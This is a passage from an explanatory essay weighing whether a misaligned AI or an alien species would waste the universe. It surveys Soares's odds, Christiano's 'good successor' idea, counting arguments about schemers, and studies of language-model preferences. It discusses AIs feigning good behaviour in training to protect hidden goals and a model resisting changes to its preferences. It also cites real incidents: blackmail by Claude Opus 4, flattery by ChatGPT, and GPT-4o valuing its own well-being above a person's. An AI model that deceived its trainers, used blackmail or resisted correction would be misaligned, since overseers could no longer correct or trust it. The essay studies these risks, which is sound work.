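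In the discussion of Soares's 2023 essay, Christiano disputed a similar argument of Yudkowsky's. As Christiano understood it, Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents behind human kindness, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict one another, and infers that few aliens would be kind. Christiano thought the list proved little unless one already assumed that kindness was rare. This is a fair objection, because any trait has a history full of accidents, including eyes, which evolved independently dozens of times. Someone in the discussion summarised his position by saying that one might start with a 50% chance that another species would be kind, since the only one we have seen is, and that the list might lower this to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

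Human kindness may also be weaker evidence than it seems. One participant hated factory farming and would have spent a large part of their own resources to end it, yet wouldn't have minded a future without chickens. Another expected that people who thought about it long enough would prefer creating new and better minds to looking after existing ones. Christiano doubted that people would give up nearly all their concern for existing creatures.

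Christiano was defending only a very slight kindness, enough for a powerful species to leave a weaker one perhaps a trillionth of the universe. That would be about two billion stars, an enormous amount for humanity. But the share of the universe's potential that anyone achieved would depend almost entirely on what the aliens did with the rest.

It is even less certain whether they would feel anything. Soares, who thinks a powerful optimiser needn't be conscious, gives odds of 1:2 or 1:3 that many, rather than few, advanced alien species are conscious. He also sees about a one in four chance that his thinking contains a huge mistake. He is more pessimistic about AI, and is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs would be conscious.

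Aliens that share some of our values could also be more dangerous than a paperclip maximiser. A species can fill galaxies with joy if it cares about conscious experience, or with torment if it is cruel, and humans show that evolution can produce both consciousness and sadism. Soares expects this overlap in values to do more good than harm on average.

### Soares's rough odds

Soares's 2022 essay sorts possible futures into seven classes and guesses how likely each would be under different rulers. In one case, a random alien species arrives tomorrow, takes over our part of the universe and shapes it to its own goals. In another, people build a superintelligence that doesn't want what they would ideally want. For the aliens, his odds from the best class to the worst are 1 : 1 : 40 : 20 : 25 : 5 : ~0. For the AI, he gives the two "Meh" classes odds of 1 : 9 and every other class about zero.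 The table converts these odds to rounded percentages, with "~0" meaning less than 0.5%.

| Class | What the future is like | Random aliens | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | Achieves at least 95% of the possible value | 1% | ~0 |
| Weak Utopia | Falls short of that, but is at least as good as glorious human civilisations everywhere | 1% | ~0 |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling the universe with lives like a fairly happy person's in 2022 | 43% | ~0 |
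| Conscious Meh | Less good, but no worse than empty, with a lot of experience | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no experience | 27% | 90% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 5% | ~0 |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | ~0 | ~0 |

Soares calls the numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and they aren't based on a model. One commenter thought that reasoning about such probabilities was no better than writing fan fiction. Another tried to fill in a set of odds but gave up because the essay didn't specify whose idea of value to use. Still, the numbers convey Soares's beliefs more precisely than words like "unlikely" would.

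Whether the aliens' future would be "worthless" depends on what it is compared with. Soares gives the aliens about a 46% chance of a future that is at least "Pretty Good", which would mean billions of galaxies full of lives that people today would be glad to live. Yet he believes that an alien future would typically hold orders of magnitude less value than one run by humans, even humans who never built superintelligence. If nobody interfered with those humans, he gives them about an 82% chance of one of the two utopias. So he can agree with Yudkowsky that aliens would waste nearly all of the universe's potential, and still think that what they produced would be far better than nothing.

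His odds depend on the unsettled question of whether a universe without consciousness can be valuable. He guesses that the most common kind of alien would feel nothing but would do something cool with its galaxies, and that on reflection people might strongly prefer such a universe to an empty one. Some of his "Pretty Good" futures may therefore contain little or no experience. A hedonist would have to reclassify these as "Unconscious Meh", which would considerably lower the odds that aliens produce a good future.

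The odds also assume that the aliens have survived inventing AI. Soares makes a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with a misaligned one. If we include those species and give their misaligned AIs the same odds as ours, the chance of a "Pretty Good" future or better falls from 46% to about 30%, and the chance of "Unconscious Meh" rises from 27% to about 48%.

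Aliens may affect how bad a random optimiser would be, even if they never come here. Soares argues that if intelligent life is common, species that expand will eventually claim everything, so new species can arise only early in the universe's history. Humanity arose fairly early, which he takes as weak to moderate evidence that other species exist, probably more than 100 million light years away. If humans died out and left nothing behind, such a species might one day put some of our galaxies to good use, whereas a paperclip maximiser would take those galaxies for itself. For this reason, a reader of Christiano thought that an expanding AI of no moral value would be much worse than humans destroying themselves with nuclear weapons.

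### Handing the world to a kind species

In 2018, Christiano asked whether people should ever be happy to let an AI with goals of its own inherit the universe. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want and a 10% chance of extinction. He wrote that comparing AIs to companies is just as accurate as the popular comparison to children, and that nobody knows whether an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies would be worth anything. His guess, if forced to make one, was that what such AIs did in pursuit of their own goals might make up for about 25% of the value people would lose by failing to align them. He added that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

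His example of a good successor is an evolved species. People would simulate the Earth and restart the simulation until evolution produced a civilisation. Shortly before its members reached our level of technology, the simulators would show them the real world and put them in charge of it. Because the newcomers would live in computers, they might think 1,000 times faster than we do. Ecological disasters wouldn't threaten them, and any AI they built would be no faster than them, so they might have a better chance of controlling it.

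Christiano would give the world to strangers because of the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him, largely because he would have wanted their help if their positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. If every civilisation handed its world to a simulated one instead of taking the 10% risk of extinction, each would lose its own world but could expect to be simulated by others and to receive worlds from them. The civilisations would in effect swap worlds, and far fewer would die out.

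A selfish civilisation could cheat by keeping its own world and accepting another. Christiano proposes testing the simulated species first and releasing only those that would do the same for others. If one in ten passed, finding a successor would take ten times as much computing. He also thinks the test would give a civilisation a selfish reason to be kind, because it might itself be in a simulation, being tested.

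One commenter distinguished two ways a successor could be good. A *directly* good successor uses our galaxies in ways that are good by our values. An *indirectly* good successor may not, but handing it our world makes it more likely that beings with our values receive a world somewhere else. This requires no signal between the two places. The idea is that civilisations that reason alike will make the same choice, so one that gives its world away can expect similar civilisations to do so too. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind, though he found the distinction blurry.

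Only a directly good successor would keep the reachable universe from being worthless. An indirectly good one might fill our galaxies with something dull, and the benefit would be in places we could never reach. The same commenter worried that anyone who both valued the aliens' happiness and wanted to cooperate with them might count the same intuition twice and be too generous.

### Telling which species are kind

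Other commenters doubted that anyone could predict what aliens would do with real power. The simulators can't watch the whole decision, because the simulated civilisation would want to run its own simulations first, and following all of those could take more computing than the simulators have. They would have to predict the outcome from partial evidence. One critic thought this might be as hard as aligning an AI, because people understand alien evolution and societies so poorly.

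Christiano was more hopeful, because anyone able to re-run evolution would have the resources to watch a species respond to thousands of different situations, and could ask some of its members to explain how their leaders make decisions. The simulators could also fake a simulation's results and see how the species reacted.

Even a small error rate could ruin the test. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 species are kind and all of them pass, but so do 5% of the others. Then 45 unkind species pass, and about 69% of the species that pass are kind. If only ten in 1,000 were kind, that share would fall to about 17%. The test is therefore least reliable when kindness is rare, which is when people would need it most.

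It is also hard to define what the test should look for. A species that gave its world to anyone would be generous, but handing control to it would be no better than handing it to a random species. So a kind species has to be one that gives its world only to other kind species, which makes the definition circular. The critic thought this could probably be fixed, but not trivially.

Christiano offered all this as a way of thinking about the question, and called the plan a hideously intractable way to make an AI. It would also mean re-running evolution and its suffering. Even if a good successor were available, he would prefer an AI that does what people want, because people could then take their time before making an irreversible choice. By contrast, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values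 change as they reflect. But he wants those AIs to be aligned, coherent and well tested first, whereas Christiano's simulated species would have goals that nobody had chosen.

One of Christiano's readers suspected that if people trusted the species with the universe because its values seemed close enough to theirs, then it was aligned after all, by luck instead of design. That may be true of directly good successors, but a species could pass Christiano's test without sharing many of our values. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* asks whether the golden rule is a valid guide. The Babyeaters are a good reason to ask, because they might hand their world to strangers who would have done the same for them, and still eat their children in any world they received.

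## An AI system trained on human data

The developers of a large language model start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent changes the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The developers then use similar methods to reward the network for acting as a helpful assistant. They never write down a utility function or draw one at random from a list of short programs. If the finished system has goals, they came from this training, so we can't learn much about them from the odds under the universal prior.

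Training also supplies a lot of information about what people want. Suppose a good future takes 8,000 bits to specify, as in Yudkowsky's illustration. If people compare two answers a million times and pick the better one each time, their choices could provide up to a million bits. So information need not be scarce, as it is when a utility function is drawn at random. It is harder to tell whether training makes the system want what people want, or only teaches it what they want while it pursues something else.

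### Counting the goals that fit the training

The usual way to extend the claim about random goals to real AI systems is a counting argument. Yudkowsky and Soares make one in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to want to move its arm smoothly, see bright colours or get approving looks from its owner. Each goal would produce a red barn in training, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much cleverer machine with more options. Many goals besides the one the developers intended fit the training, so the AI will probably end up with one of those instead.

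Carlsmith has made a similar argument about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training only to pursue some other goal later. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, whereas a schemer could want almost anything. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer him with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets all 992 examples right can give any of these sums for each remaining pair, so about 10⁴³⁰⁰⁹⁶⁵⁶¹ functions fit the training data. Nearly all of them get nearly every new problem wrong. If each were equally likely, the network would have learned nothing useful, yet such networks do work on problems they haven't seen.

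This isn't because networks can't represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than a coin toss on new ones. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, found one that was right 98.5% of the time, even though many of the bad ones were close by.

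Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only two possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50% chance. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random from the whole circle. "Most goals" is similarly ambiguous unless one specifies how training picks them.

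### Weighing the goals instead

The criticism defeats any argument that counts all goals equally, but goals can also be weighted. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, several participants weighted them by simplicity. One argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. A program that pursues helpfulness has to specify helpfulness, whereas a shorter program could pursue whatever the next few bits of memory happened to spell, such as "aardvark" or "abacus". On this view, a network learns to add because addition is simple, and more settings of its numbers produce simple functions than complicated ones. This weighting would still favour a wrong goal if it were simpler than the right one.

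Suppose the intended goal takes 100 bits and a substitute takes 80, and both fit all the training examples. Weighted by length, the substitute is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. But a single example in which the two goals require different actions could rule out the substitute. Another participant cited a real case of an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. Countless bizarre goals would also have fitted the new levels, but the agent learned to collect the coin.

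The first participant objected that an example rules out a goal only if the agent openly acts on that goal. An AI that understood it was in training could have any goal and still give the right answers, to stop its developers from changing it. No training example would then distinguish a good goal from a bad one. The video-game agent was far too simple to do this, and the participant wasn't sure this was a good way to think about today's language models either. The order in which an AI learns things may therefore matter a lot. If it had a good goal before it understood its training well enough to deceive anyone, it would have a reason to protect that goal.

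Belrose and Pope put the chance that AIs will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They think gradient descent is biased against scheming, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle cue. This is some evidence, but too little to justify such a low figure. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare, and an AI could also have a bad goal without hiding it.

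In the discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one participant used made-up numbers to illustrate how little the starting odds may matter. The chance that a random network capable of superintelligence is friendly might be one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. If the network came from training on human text, the chance might be around 20%, and after further training perhaps 50%. The essay's author replied that only a tiny share of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, but natural selection produces legs easily. Nobody knows whether it is as easy to find a training process that reliably produces good goals. A counting argument can't settle that, although the author agreed that it should carry some weight when nothing better is available.

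### Strange drives or human ones

Besides the counting argument, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that training tends to produce whatever drive most easily improves behaviour straight away. Squirrels hoard nuts without planning for winter, because an urge to hoard could evolve much more easily than an understanding of winter. People like sugar for similar reasons, and modern sweets satisfy that taste but harm their health. Yudkowsky and Soares think that chatbots have acquired a drive to flatter in this way. Doing what helps people and doing what makes them press "thumbs up" both fit the training data, and chatbots seem to have learned the second.

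Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an informal online poll to illustrate how far people have moved from what evolution "trained" them to do. It asked whether people would pay a mysterious being a dollar to put one of their chromosomes into each of a million children, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 people, 48.9% said no, and at a price of $10,000 only 30% said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers aren't typical and the being sounded shady.

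The book concludes that a mature AI's preferences will be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mixture of many odd drives, not a single wish for paperclips. But they add, in *Resources for Chapter 5*, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. So if the AI doesn't want flourishing people for their own sake, the best outcome by its standards will use matter for something other than people.

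Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison with evolution. (They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and write that critics think their work will destroy the world.) Evolution can change an animal's brain only through its genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like a person learning than a species evolving. Barnett and his colleagues argue that you do get what you train for, in the sense that a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

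The two sides also interpret the same failures differently. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs steer in "alien directions" that mostly coincide with helpfulness, and that unusual cases expose the difference. Their examples include the AI model Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are distinctly human. They are right that these behaviours don't look like the product of a random goal. An AI that learned from human writing starts with human concepts, which a goal drawn at random from short programs would almost never contain.

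A drive can come from people and still lead to a worthless future. People want approval, for example, but an optimiser that pursued only approval could fill the galaxies with simple minds that approve of everything. The relevant comparison for an AI trained on human data is with human values that have a part missing. How much the future is worth then depends on which part is missing and how hard the AI optimises.

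### What language models seem to prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the preferences of 23 existing language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent. Then they gave each outcome the average utility and spread that best predicted the answers.

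This worked better in larger models. A perfectly consistent agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples broke this rule by forming a cycle, with C preferred to A. The value that larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest just over 60% of the time.

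The models' preferences were only partly reassuring. Larger models ranked outcomes lower if an AI gained power by force. But GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Different models' preferences also became more alike as model size increased, which would not happen if their goals were independent and random. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this trend to the overlap in the models' training text.

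Whether such a system would expand depends partly on how it discounts the future. Given a choice between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later, GPT-4o discounted hyperbolically, meaning its impatience fell as the delay grew. An agent that discounted this way, starting at 1% a year, would give a reward in the Andromeda galaxy about 1/25,000 of its full weight, enough to make sending a probe worthwhile. A constant rate of 1% a year would rule the journey out. However, hypothetical choices about money over five years are a very weak basis for predicting what an AI would do over millions of years.

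Later work has reproduced the consistency in some tests and failed to find it in others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-back choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. But the paper also reports a gap between the preferences a model states and what motivates its behaviour.

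Other experiments find less consistent preferences. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), several models favoured tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time. If each value had one fixed average and they all had the same spread, the models should have favoured tradition over stimulation about 91% of the time, but they did so only 50% of the time. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the details of statements gradually and checked whether the models' preferences moved steadily in one direction. For example, anyone who prefers mild pain to moderate pain should also prefer moderate pain to severe pain. The models were much less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and the paper recommends some scepticism about "emergent values" until models pass such tests almost perfectly.

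The values a model expresses also depend on context. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared about 95,000 human responses with 150,000 model queries and found a stable core of values in advanced models, but the answers still varied when the researchers repeated a question. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that models under pressure shifted from pleasure and exploration towards security and achieving goals. These findings are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' results, because a model can have a consistent average over many questions and still answer any one of them unpredictably.

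In most of these experiments, models say what they would choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead has them choose between realistic tasks. It notes that some previous findings covered only Anthropic's Claude models and five features of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Choosing a task is closer to acting on a goal than saying what one would choose, but it is still very different from deciding what to do with a galaxy.

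### Why today's preferences may be a poor guide

A much more capable system might bring about outcomes that are nothing like the 500 on Mazeika and colleagues' list. Two goals can favour the same choices about pet parrots and property rights but completely different uses for a star, like Alexander's train lines, which run together before they diverge. Greater capability could also change the balance between an AI's drives. Yudkowsky and Soares describe friendly behaviour as the point where many internal forces happen to balance in present conditions. A cleverer AI with control over its surroundings might settle into different behaviour.

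Developers also train models to give friendly answers, so a friendly answer is weak evidence of a friendly goal. Barnett and colleagues object that one could say the same of anyone. A coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. This is a good objection to assuming that AIs have secret murderous plans, but a less persuasive reason to trust AIs' descriptions of themselves. We know from long experience why people usually bring in cookies. We have much less experience with AIs, and none with an AI that could act without constraints.

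Belrose and Pope doubt that a trained AI has any inner goal that explains its behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that proposes many operation plans, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and chooses the safest. As the number of plans grows, they expect the planner to find ones that fool the scoring system, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever without performing any surgery, rather than to start blackmailing the hospital's managers. That is a good reason not to expect scheming from such a system. But a hospital that never performs surgery is worthless as a hospital, and an AI that searched the same way for uses of the reachable universe might also choose something worthless.

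There is also some evidence that present preferences could last. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, and larger models ranked the big reversals lower. They stress that this doesn't mean the models resist change. If future systems did, the preferences they had when they became powerful enough to resist would matter a great deal.

### A small weight on human good

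An AI trained on human writing might care slightly about what is good for people. Suppose its utility function gives people's good a weight of 0.1% and something worthless the other 99.9%, and a unit of each takes the same resources to produce. How the AI divides its resources depends on how utility grows as it produces more of each. If utility rises in proportion to the resources used for each, a galaxy used for the worthless product adds 999 times as much utility as one used for people's good, so the AI would use none for people's good.

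If each score rises with the logarithm of the resources, every further galaxy adds less than the one before. The AI does best when the last bit of resources spent on each side adds the same amount. With *a* galaxies for the worthless product and *b* for the good, this happens when:

0.999 / *a* = 0.001 / *b*

The good then gets exactly 0.1% of the total. The two sides could also follow different rules, which gives these results for 20 billion galaxies:

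| Score from the worthless product | Score from the good | Galaxies for the good |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | In proportion | None |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 20 million |
| In proportion | Logarithmic | A thousandth of one |
| Logarithmic | In proportion | All but 999 |

So the same small weight can produce almost any result. The outcome can also depend on the resources needed to make each product. In the first row, the good would get everything if each unit took less than 1/999 of the resources needed for a unit of the worthless product. In the second row, it would get 0.1% regardless.

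Mazeika and colleagues found that logarithmic curves often fitted the models' answers very well when they varied the amount of a single thing, such as the number of lives saved. This slightly favours the second row. But they didn't ask the models how to divide a budget between two things. As they note, any change to the utility numbers that keeps the outcomes in the same order represents the same preferences, so a good fit doesn't show how an AI would share out galaxies.

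The calculation also assumes that the AI has the right idea of human good and merely gives it a low weight. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming this. They imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant any wish without safeguards, so that people would destroy themselves the first time somebody wished for it. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count every life form as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences could also interfere, just as a person who wants to preserve nature would still remove the parasites. These are examples rather than predictions, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up such a preference at all.

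Christiano and Soares disagreed about even smaller amounts of concern in the discussion of Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares argued that an AI that was indifferent to people would kill them, because it could use the energy of the Sun and of living things, and because people might build a rival. Christiano replied that sparing humanity would use only between a billionth and a trillionth of a powerful AI's resources, mainly because keeping the Earth habitable might delay it by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on creatures and causes they barely care about. Because sparing people would take so little, even a tiny preference for or against them would determine whether the AI did it.

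In the first row of the table, each galaxy used for the good is one that can't be used for something else. Sparing people is different, because the AI can do it completely with a tiny share of its resources. Suppose it cares about their survival a millionth as much as about turning the whole reachable universe into its favourite product. If sparing them reduces the amount of that product by a billionth, the gain is a thousand times the loss, so the AI spares them even if its scores rise in proportion to resources.

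But the AI has to care about the people who already exist. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation instead of leaving the existing humans alone. He considers slight concern of the right kind almost as hard to achieve as full alignment. Christiano thinks preferences form in such a messy way that nobody can be confident an AI won't have this kind of concern. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, partly because AIs might fight one another, or might kill people while the AIs were still too weak to ignore them. Soares didn't claim to be highly confident either, and said that humanity might get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo.

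Christiano's argument is about whether people survive, and it gives little reason to expect the rest of the universe to be saved. An AI that kept a billionth of its resources for humanity would leave people 20 of the 20 billion galaxies, vastly more than they have ever had. Yudkowsky and Soares would still call the loss of the other galaxies a "cosmic-scale tragedy".
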